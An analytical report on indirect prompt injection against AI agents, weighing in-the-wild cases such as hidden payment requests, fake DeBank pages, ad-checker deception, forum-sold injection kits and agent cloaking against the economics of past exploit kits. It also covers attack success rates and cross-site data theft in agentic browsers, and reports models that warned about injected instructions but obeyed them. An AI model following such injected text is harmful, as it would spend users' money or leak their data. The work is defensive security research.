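| Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The smaller models did worst, following 8 percent of the injections in plain text. The researchers attribute the plain-text result to the loss of clues that a piece of text is out of place, such as code that makes it invisible. The other three forms preserve these clues, but converting a page to plain text removes them, making the injection harder to distinguish from the rest of the page.

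Errors occurred mainly because the longer forms did not fit into some models' memory. Excluding the failed trials would raise the HTML rate only from 1.1 to 1.4 percent, so errors do not explain most of the gap. They could explain more of it if they occurred mainly in the smaller models, which were the most easily fooled and the most likely to fail on long pages.

In six trials, the model produced a warning about the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

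These percentages are weak evidence about theft, because a model counted as fooled if it did something like printing random numbers instead of a summary, and it could not pay anyone or send data. Most of the injections were also crude, and a criminal who tested different wordings on a particular agent would probably succeed more often.

### Whether malicious injections are increasing

In April 2026, Google published its own search of Common Crawl for malicious cases. It also started by searching for typical phrases. It then used its AI model, Gemini, to classify the purpose of each suspicious text and assess whether the text was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results.

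Google's examples resemble those of Khodayari and colleagues. Some injections were meant to make AI assistants change their tone as a joke, add useful context to a summary or recommend a business. One was meant to lure AI crawlers to a page that sends text forever. A few were meant to steal data, and Google's example of these was a website author's experiment. Others contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to succeed.

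Security researchers had published much better techniques for stealing data in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them and concluded that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale". The two studies searched the same archive with similar methods and would have missed many of the same pages, so they are not independent evidence.

Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that rate continued, the number would triple in a year. But Google did not publish the counts, and a rise from 25 cases to 33 would be much weaker evidence of growth than one from 2,500 to 3,300. The editions also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, so a larger edition could by itself account for the increase. Google does not say whether it adjusted for edition size.

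Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, a news article on Google's study and another from the same week, describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. A rate of 8 pages per million, most of them harmless, supports "slowly but surely" better than "filling up".

### Pages that tried to take money

Security companies have published individual cases that are more worrying than the averages. In March 2026, Unit 42 described 12 pages from its own monitoring, several of which tried to obtain payments or donations. In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the security company Forcepoint, added ten cases, two of which also sought payments or donations. In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a group of payment sites.

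The reports overlap, so their counts cannot simply be added together. The table lists each attempt to obtain money from an agent once.

| What the agent was supposed to pay for | Amount | Reported by | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence for a fake programming tool | $3 | Zscaler | Only in Zscaler's own test |
| Running shoes | $45 | Unit 42, Zscaler | None |
| A transfer to a PayPal account | $5,000 | Unit 42, Sewani | None |
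| A subscription to an AI service | Not given | Unit 42 | None |
| A donation to a site offering 3D models | Not given | Unit 42 | None |
| A donation to another site | Not given | Sewani | None |

The first two rows belong to the same group of sites, which leaves at most five separate operations.

Some of these attacks may not have been serious. Sewani considers the instruction to transfer $5,000 an attack ready for immediate use, because it specified the exact amount and every step. But it could just as well have been a joke. The PayPal account had the same name as one of the two websites that carried the instruction, which would make its owner easy to trace, and few people would let an agent send $5,000 unsupervised.

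The same doubt applies to several of Sewani's other cases. One injection was a demand for a secret key, but it also included the word "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise. Another was a request for a poem about corn, and a third was an instruction to scatter the word "cows" through any summary of the page. Sewani suggests that similar wording on different sites is a sign of organised tooling. The larger study makes this less likely, since 54 templates covered nearly all of its injections and most of those were pranks or defences, which people evidently copy from one another.

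Unit 42 also breaks down all its detections by purpose but doesn't give the total number. Irrelevant output was the most common purpose, at 28.6 percent. Data destruction accounted for 14.2 percent and unauthorised payments for 6.2 percent. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, only about 1 percent of injections contained destructive commands or anything similar. The difference probably comes from the pages each team started with, so neither set of percentages can be assumed to be typical of the whole web.

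### The $3 licence

Zscaler's first case is the most developed attempt to get money from agents. The attackers invented a Python library (a package of reusable code) and wrote a documentation page for it, filled with search terms so that it would rank highly when a person or an agent looked for help with a coding error. Hidden instructions on the page presented a $3 licence key as the fix. The attackers accepted cards and the cryptocurrency ether, and a script displayed a fake key after payment. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the site could also make money from people.

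To see whether this would work, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, set no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox without real money. It tried the agent with 26 different models, and four of them paid: two Llama models from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler calls the results "measurable real-world impact", which overstates what happened in a simulation. It also does not say how often it ran each model, so the results do not show how likely an agent is to pay on any one visit.

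The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the page. Zscaler suggests that the attackers may have used the wallet in earlier attacks, though the money could also have come from their other sites. Zscaler connected the fake library to ten repositories on GitHub, a website for sharing code, each of which led to a similar site. One of these sites was the shoe shop that Unit 42 had reported in March, where the price was $45 and buyers could pay in cryptocurrency. Zscaler does not say whether the sites shared a wallet, and a payment record would not show whether a person or an agent had sent the money, so it is unclear whether any agent lost money to the attackers.

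The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, lists financial losses as a result of Zscaler's two cases, but nothing in Zscaler's report supports this.

SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* quotes Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, who suspects that the attackers deliberately asked for only $1 to $5. Such small amounts might not set off fraud alerts and would fall within the spending limits users typically give their agents. The price of the shoes shows that the group did not always keep to that range. Small payments also require many victims, since a hundred agents would have to pay $3 each to match one of Angler's $300 ransoms.

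### Using an AI system to reach people

Other attackers wanted an AI system to help them deceive people. Unit 42 first reported a case of this kind in December 2025. A web page sold "military" glasses at a fake discount, with invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden instructions to approve it, aimed at AI systems that check advertisements for scams. If such a system obeyed, the advertisement could run and customers would lose their money.

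This page's author put far more work into it than the pranksters put into theirs. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page. The author made some of the text too small to see or the same colour as the background, encoded some of it and translated some into other languages. A script assembled another copy after a delay, so that a quick inspection would miss it. Even so, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled an advertisement checker in actual use.

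Zscaler's second case was similar. Attackers copied the website of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hid instructions in the copy for AI systems to rank it as the genuine site. A person who asked an assistant for DeBank's address might then get the copy's address instead.

Zscaler tested the same 26 models on this page, and the results depended heavily on what else the model had to go on:

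- With the real DeBank site available for comparison, no model accepted the fake.
- With other web pages but not the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
- With only the fake page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

These results are less alarming than those of the payment test, because an assistant searching for DeBank would normally find the real site too, and the attack failed every time it did.

### Tools for sale

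Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) reports that criminals had begun advertising on closed forums tools for indirect prompt injection. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month, less than a third of the monthly rent for a Blackhole server. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain injections.

The emails contain white text on a white background, which a person does not see but an AI assistant may read. One sample PDF looks like a confidentiality agreement but contains an instruction to send all the user's spreadsheets to an outside address. Antivirus programs on VirusTotal did not flag it because it contains no malware. Proofpoint was not sure that an AI system would process the instruction, because of where the seller had placed it in the file.

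The calendar invitations exploit programs that add a meeting to the calendar before the recipient has accepted it. The injection is disguised as the agenda, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings might read it without the user having opened anything, which makes the attack close to a drive-by download. In Proofpoint's example, the injected instructions are to upload the user's data and then delete the evidence.

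According to Proofpoint, the sellers also planned a form of malvertising that would place injections in online advertisements, for instance in an image's description. Proofpoint does not report finding such an advertisement on a real site.

The sellers of these tools expect to find buyers, but their offers do not show that the tools work. Proofpoint reproduced the tools' output but did not report testing it on any AI assistant, and it calls the methods "still experimental". It also gives no sales figures.

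Proofpoint found that criminals had been slower to target AI systems than many security managers had expected. It says attacks on people still work very well, so criminals have little reason to change. It expects this to shift as more AI systems become available to attack. Until then, the danger is mostly potential. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, kept prompt injection at the top of its 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models, despite few incidents (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

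In October, an email much like the ones Proofpoint's sellers offered turned up in a real campaign. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an analysis of it by the security company Barracuda. The message looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past spam filters. Opening its password-protected attachment would lead to malware or a stolen password. Hidden text was meant to make the recipient's AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent.

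The attackers were therefore still targeting a person, and the assistant gave them a second chance if the person overlooked the message. Barracuda did not say how many people received the message, and Mascellino does not report whether any assistant followed the hidden text.

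## Which parts of the exploit-kit business carry over to AI agents

Criminals could reach AI agents through the same hacked pages and advertisements that brought people to exploit kits, and websites can already tell many agents apart from human visitors. The payload is less comparable, because a hijacked agent can do only what its permissions allow. Patching is mostly different, because exploit kits depended on computers whose owners had not installed updates, whereas a company that hosts an AI model can change it for every user at once.

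### Traffic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts as places where a browsing agent could encounter an injection. An injection is only text, so an attacker could put it directly on a hacked page without redirecting anyone. But an attacker who pastes the text into thousands of pages has to edit every page to change it, losing the central control that redirects gave the kits' customers. Frames and advertisements avoid this problem because their content comes from a server that the attacker controls.

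Not every agent reads frames, though. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with an AI agent built in or added on. They tested one of these, ChatGPT Atlas, both with and without its Agent Mode, for a total of eight set-ups. In four set-ups (Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet), the agent read frames from other websites. In the other four it apparently did not, so a malicious advertisement in a frame would not have affected it.

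Atlas and Claude for Chrome seemed to receive frames from other sites only as images. Text outside the visible part of a frame did not reach them, and hidden text probably would not have either.

### Recognising agents

Exploit kits checked each visitor's browser and plugins before attacking. Many AI agents make the browser check easy by identifying themselves in their requests. For example, when ChatGPT fetches a page for a user, the request includes the name ChatGPT-User. *A Whole New World* (2025) proposes a form of cloaking that uses this identification to send the malicious page only to agents, so a user who opened the same URL to check it would find nothing wrong.

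In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often popular sites treat agents differently. In October 2026 they visited pages on 4,705 sites as Chrome and under 15 other identities, eight of them AI systems. They compared these visits with repeated Chrome visits, which showed how much each page changed on its own.

Sites that treated AI visitors differently usually refused them. When requests came from a university network, between 18 and 28 percent of sites refused a visitor using a given AI name, but only 3 to 5 percent sent it a different page. Most of those page differences had little to do with AI, since 2.9 percent of sites also sent a different page to a research bot that the team had invented.

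Chen and colleagues checked suspicious passages by hand and found four sites that sent AI systems text they did not send to browsers. Three sent harmless material, such as documentation for coding agents. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI agents a bank's sponsored text that it did not send to ordinary browsers or Google's search crawler. The text was advertising, but a criminal could use the same method.

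The result is only weak evidence that criminals are not cloaking. The team could not send requests from the AI companies' internet addresses, so a server that checked addresses as well as names could have shown them the harmless page. Criminals also have more reason to use small or disposable sites than popular ones. Still, of the 77 sites where the team's software detected text written for AI systems, 76 also sent it to Chrome, so most people who write such text evidently don't hide it from browsers.

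Sites that refuse agents could protect them by accident, because the agents never read any injection on those sites. The effect is probably smaller than the 18 to 28 percent suggests. Chen and colleagues took 180 pages that had refused their imitation of Anthropic's page-fetching service and requested them through the real service, which obtained 77 percent.

An attacker also learns less from a name such as ChatGPT-User than from a list of plugin versions. The name does not show what the agent has permission to do, so the attacker cannot easily pick out agents that can spend money. An agent working inside the user's own browser may not identify itself at all. But attackers have less need to choose targets if they can show every visitor the same text with no extra effort.

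### How often attacks succeed

Published success rates for injections range from zero to 92 percent, depending on the model, its defences and the number of attempts. The most detailed figures come from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan. The test uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions to hijack AI agents, chosen because they worked on several models. They include attempts to steal data and make payments.

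Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports attacks by professional testers on agents that use a browser. The test covered 129 simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each. The same card describes a coding test with an automated attacker. Gray Swan trained the attacker on 40 tasks using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each task against newer ones.

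The results include two kinds of defence. Probes check what the agent has just read for signs of an injection, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. Auto mode combines the two.

| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Defences against injection | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1, 10 and 15 | None | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% |
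| Gray Swan's attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 1, 10 and 15 | None | 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% |
| Gray Swan's attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | Not known | 9.2% |
| Gray Swan's attacks | Most other companies' models | 15 | Not known | 24–53% |
| Coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per task | None | 9.3% of attempts, 31 of 40 tasks |
| Coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per task | Probes | 2.1% of attempts, 18 of 40 tasks |
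| Browser | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 per task | None | 31.5% of attempts, 81 of 129 tasks |
| Browser | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 per task | Auto mode | 0.08% of attempts, 1 of 129 tasks |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per task | None | 3.7% of attempts, 11 of 129 tasks |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per task | Auto mode | None |

For Gray Swan's attacks, the percentage is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. For the coding and browser tests, it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. The Opus rows for the browser test come from runs where the model could reason before acting.

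Fable 5.1 looks about 90 times as vulnerable in the coding test as it does to a single Gray Swan attack. The main reason is probably that Gray Swan's list of attacks is fixed, while the coding test's automated attacker had practised on the same tasks. Changing a fixed list can also change the results. Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0 percent in July to 4.8 percent in September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

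Anthropic considers its coding test deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers seldom know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points hold for attempts on somebody else's agent, but an attacker can also subscribe to the same service and test wordings in private. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing* (2025) describes software that automates this by using an AI model to rewrite failed attacks. Every product tested blocked simple attacks, but by the tenth round even the best ones failed in 58 to 74 percent of cases. The products have changed since then, so the percentages are less informative than the method.

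Opus 5's perfect score in the browser test leaves room for a small failure rate. The test had about 1,290 attempts. If one attempt in a thousand really succeeded, a run of that length would still contain no successes about 28 percent of the time:

(1 − 0.001)^1290 ≈ 0.28

This assumes that the attempts were independent. Ten attempts at the same task are probably alike, so the test is less informative than 1,290 independent attempts would be. The attacks may also have been easier to stop than new ones, since testers developed the browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's September card.

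These rates come from tests built around an attack, and the browser test counts only agents that have seen the injection. They are therefore more comparable to Angler's 40 percent, which applied to people who had received an exploit, than to the 4 percent of all visitors who became infected. On a real website, some agents would leave before reading the malicious text, and others would never receive it.

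Averages can also hide a few attacks that work very well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100, while rates for some rival models reached 92 percent. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, the rate would have been 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The lower measured rates suggest that some targets were much harder than others, so a criminal could look for the easy ones.

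### What a hijacked agent can do

An exploit kit's customer could install almost any Windows program on a victim's computer, and the program stayed there after the browser closed. A hijacked agent can misuse only the accounts, files and tools available to it. If it can only summarise pages, the attacker may be able to do no more than make it write a false summary. Hijacking a coding agent is closer to an exploit-kit infection, because many coding agents can run programs.

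An agent in a logged-in browser can be valuable to an attacker without any malware. A password stealer in 2012 had to wait for its victim to log in to a bank, but the agent may already have access. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an attack that Brave demonstrated on Comet, a rival browser. When the user asked for a summary of a page, hidden text on the page made the agent fetch a one-time password from the user's email.

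Browsers normally enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's pages. If a user has a bank's site and an attacker's site open at once, an agent that can read both can carry information between them, so the user's protection depends on the agent ignoring the attacker's instructions.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner concluded that a successful injection could expose data from other sites in four of the seven browsers: Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. They carried out the theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, a malicious page stole text from a frame inside it. In the other, a malicious frame stole text from the page around it. The second version is more worrying because the frame could be an advertisement on a page that contains private information, while other protections usually keep private information out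 of frames.

The evidence for the other three browsers is less direct. They had the abilities the attack requires, but refused the simple injections that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried. The researchers did not set out to write better ones. Their basic test made the attacker's job easier, because the user's own request told the agent to do what the page instructed. OpenAI, which makes Atlas, declined their report on the grounds that it did not include a complete injection attack.

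The possible damage varied a good deal between browsers. Claude for Chrome could run its own scripts on any page, which made it the closest to an exploit kit's victim. It could also read passwords displayed as dots, as could Atlas in Agent Mode if the user had logged in. Microsoft's Copilot could read every open tab in Edge without asking, but it could not type into a page, which removes one easy way to send the information to an attacker.

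*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) also concludes that the same-origin policy cannot by itself stop agents from making unauthorised transfers of data between sites. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports working attacks that stole data and recommends extending the policy to agents.

An attacker's control of an agent often ends with the task, so the attacker has less to resell than with an infected computer. Agents that remember earlier conversations may be an exception. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how a user might ask an agent to summarise a fake bank page today and ask it for the bank's phone number next month. The agent could give the number from the fake page without any injection. The researchers saw Atlas, Gemini and Comet combine information from different sites in this way, but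 did not carry out the bank attack.

### Updates for everyone at once

Central updating is the largest difference between exploit kits and attacks on agents. Half of the computers with a vulnerable version of Flash still lacked the fix after 247 days. When a company improves a hosted model or its defences, every user can have the new version with the next request, so an attacker cannot keep earning money for years from people who forgot to update.

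Users are still exposed until the company learns of an attack and develops a fix. Cloaking could lengthen that time by hiding the attack from investigators.

Old models also remain in use after better ones come out. Some requests that trigger Fable 5.1's safeguards against misuse go to Opus 4.8 instead, as happened in 23 percent of the runs in Gray Swan's test. Without defences, Opus 4.8 did far worse than Opus 5 in the browser test. But in Gray Swan's test, attacks succeeded about as often in the runs that Opus 4.8 completed (0.06 percent) as in those that Fable 5.1 completed itself (0.07 percent).

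A new model can be more vulnerable to attack than an existing one. In the July browser test without defences, attacks succeeded 0.9 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7 percent of the time against the more capable Mythos 5. Auto mode stopped every attack on both. A company that moved its users to a more vulnerable model without such a defence would expose them all on the same day.

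A Java update could permanently fix a specific bug, but no update so far has eliminated prompt injection as a class of attack. Agents have to read untrusted text to be useful, and the models behind them cannot perfectly separate information from instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. *Building Browser Agents* makes a similar point about injection detectors, which make attacks less likely to succeed but do not eliminate the whole class.

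Patch lag could return with self-hosted agents, which people and businesses run on their own computers. Their owners have to install new models and defences themselves, and might delay for fear of breaking something, as businesses did with Java. Nobody seems to have measured this delay yet. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of all agents are self-hosted and their owners update as slowly as Flash users did. An attack that hosted agents block immediately would still work on about 9 percent of all agents after 30 days and 6 percent after 180 days.

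### One attack for many users

A few hosted models can serve a very large number of people. Kit authors had to handle many combinations of browsers and plugins, but users of the same hosted agent may all be using the same model. Anthropic points out that one injection on a public page could compromise any agent that reads it, and the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

Even users of different models can be vulnerable to the same attack. Gray Swan assembled more than a thousand attacks that carried over from one model to another, and attacks developed against Opus 4.7 still worked on later Claude models when those models had no extra defences. This gives criminals a reason to invest in one strong attack, as they once invested in exploits for Java.

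The same concentration helps defenders. A company that sees an injection in one user's session can block it for all other users. A Java exploit kept working after it became public, but an attack on a hosted agent might lose most of its value the day the company notices it. An attacker would therefore have to earn back the cost quickly or avoid being noticed.

### What a hijack would have to earn

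The earlier profit formula can show when an attack on agents would pay. It used p for the price of a thousand visits, R for the monthly rent of the attack tool, N for monthly visits, s for the success rate and v for the average income per success. Some visitors to a page are people, so the calculation also needs the share of visitors that are agents, a. The break-even income per hijacked agent is

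v = (p + 1000 × R / N) / (1000 × a × s)

All the inputs are illustrative. The table assumes 300,000 visits a month at $3 per thousand, the highest price in the 2012 traffic market. It sets the rent at $150 a month, the starting price of the injection tools on criminal forums. The rent adds $0.50 per thousand visits, for a total of $3.50.

| Share of visiting agents hijacked | If all visitors are agents | If 10% are agents | If 1% are agents |
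|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3.50 | $35 | $350 |
| 1% | $0.35 | $3.50 | $35 |
| 8% | $0.04 | $0.44 | $4.38 |

The range of success rates is realistic for tests, though perhaps not for real websites. In Gray Swan's test, single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. The success rate against Sonnet 5 in the browser test was close to 1 percent, and the smaller models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed 8 percent of the plain-text injections.

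The share of visitors that are agents matters as much as the success rate. Angler infections earned an average of $5.39 each, by Talos's figures. An attacker who earned that much per hijacked agent would need about two thirds of visitors to be agents to break even at a success rate of 0.1 percent. At a success rate of 8 percent, one visitor in a hundred would be enough.

If every hijacked agent paid for the $3 fake licence, an attacker with a 1 percent success rate would break even once about 12 percent of visitors were agents. But v is an average over all hijacked agents, including those that cannot spend money. If only one in ten could pay, v would be 30 cents, and the attacker would lose money even if every visitor were an agent.

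The sellers of the fake licence tried to attract visitors through search results, so they may have paid nothing for each visit. Without the $3 for traffic, every figure in the table falls by six sevenths, and the $35 in the middle row becomes $5. A criminal who already sends people from hacked pages to scams could add an injection for agents at a similarly low cost, much as the Windigo gang found a separate use for each kind of device.

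### Whether criminals will find it worthwhile

In the April 2026 study that found little serious activity, Google said it expected attacks on agents to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and AI is making attacks cheaper to carry out. The break-even formula also suggests that attacks will grow, since more agents with more permissions would raise both a and v.

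Florêncio and Herley give the best reason for doubt in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Nearly everyone has some weakness that an attacker could use, yet most internet users escape harm each year. Florêncio and Herley argue that this is because an attack on millions of people has to make money on average, not just work in a particular case. Knowing the name of someone's dog might open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

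The same could be true of many injections that researchers have demonstrated. An attack that needs a particular agent, a logged-in account and a user who makes the right request may work perfectly in a demonstration but almost never on a public page. Each condition reduces the average income per visit. An attacker who earns $100 from one agent in 100,000 makes $1 per thousand visits, which is less than the traffic costs.

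Florêncio and Herley's argument is consistent with some mass attacks succeeding. Exploit kits were thriving when they published it, because Java exploits worked reliably on a large share of ordinary computers. An injection that works on a widely used agent could be profitable for the same reason. AI may also make the attacks they considered hopeless cheaper, since an AI system could search a million social media accounts for dogs' names much more cheaply than people could.

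Before they switch to attacking agents, criminals also have to expect to make more money from them than from their other victims. Large groups left exploit kits in 2016, when they could probably still have made money from them, because email paid better. Proofpoint has found that deceiving people still works well. A fake error message can persuade a visitor to install malware whether or not the visitor uses an agent. Attacks on agents could therefore be profitable for some time before many criminals prefer them.

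### Restricting what agents can do

Attacks on Java nearly ended after browsers and Java itself restricted applets. The closest equivalents for agents are requiring confirmation before an action, limiting permissions and browsing while logged out. These measures reduce the value of a successful injection, while training a model to resist injections reduces how often they succeed. In the break-even formula, halving the value or the success rate has the same effect on the attacker's income.

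Asking the user to confirm an action resembles click-to-play for plugins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that agents often foiled their simple injections by asking the user before acting. They doubt this is reliable, because earlier research found that people overlook security warnings and tire of them. Confirmation is also more of a burden on users of agents than it was on users of plugins, because few people needed a Java applet on an average day, while an agent is meant to act for its user.

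Auto mode avoids some of this burden by having software decide which actions to block. It provides the strongest numerical evidence, with attacks' success rate against Opus 4.8 falling from 31.5 to 0.08 percent. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result doesn't separate the effect of blocking actions from that of detecting injections. Detection alone did less in the coding test, reducing the rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.3 to 2.1 percent, but the two tests differ too much for a comparison to show how much blocking adds.

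Limited permissions give firmer protection when the browser enforces them and the model cannot influence them. Firefox's AI Mode sends the model the text of a page only after the user clicks a button, and leaves out any frames. The model cannot type into pages, so an injection cannot make it submit a form. Claude for Chrome blocks access to some sensitive sites, such as banks. Google limits its agent in Chrome to websites related to the task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how the browser decides which sites qualify, or whether a malicious page could influence the decision.

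Logged-out browsing removes much of what an attacker might steal. In Atlas's Agent Mode, the agent could not see personalised pages or text the user had typed until the user switched to the logged-in setting. That setting stays on, so someone who turns it on for one purchase could leave the agent logged in while it reads unrelated sites.

The evidence for all these restrictions comes from tests and from the design of the products. Researchers have not yet seen real attacks disappear, as they did with Java. Restrictions also make agents less useful, which gives companies a reason not to impose them. According to the University of Washington, Firefox's AI Mode was the least risky of the seven browsers and also the most limited. Roesner said companies were releasing agentic browsers under competitive pressure, and the paper advises people to avoid them for now.
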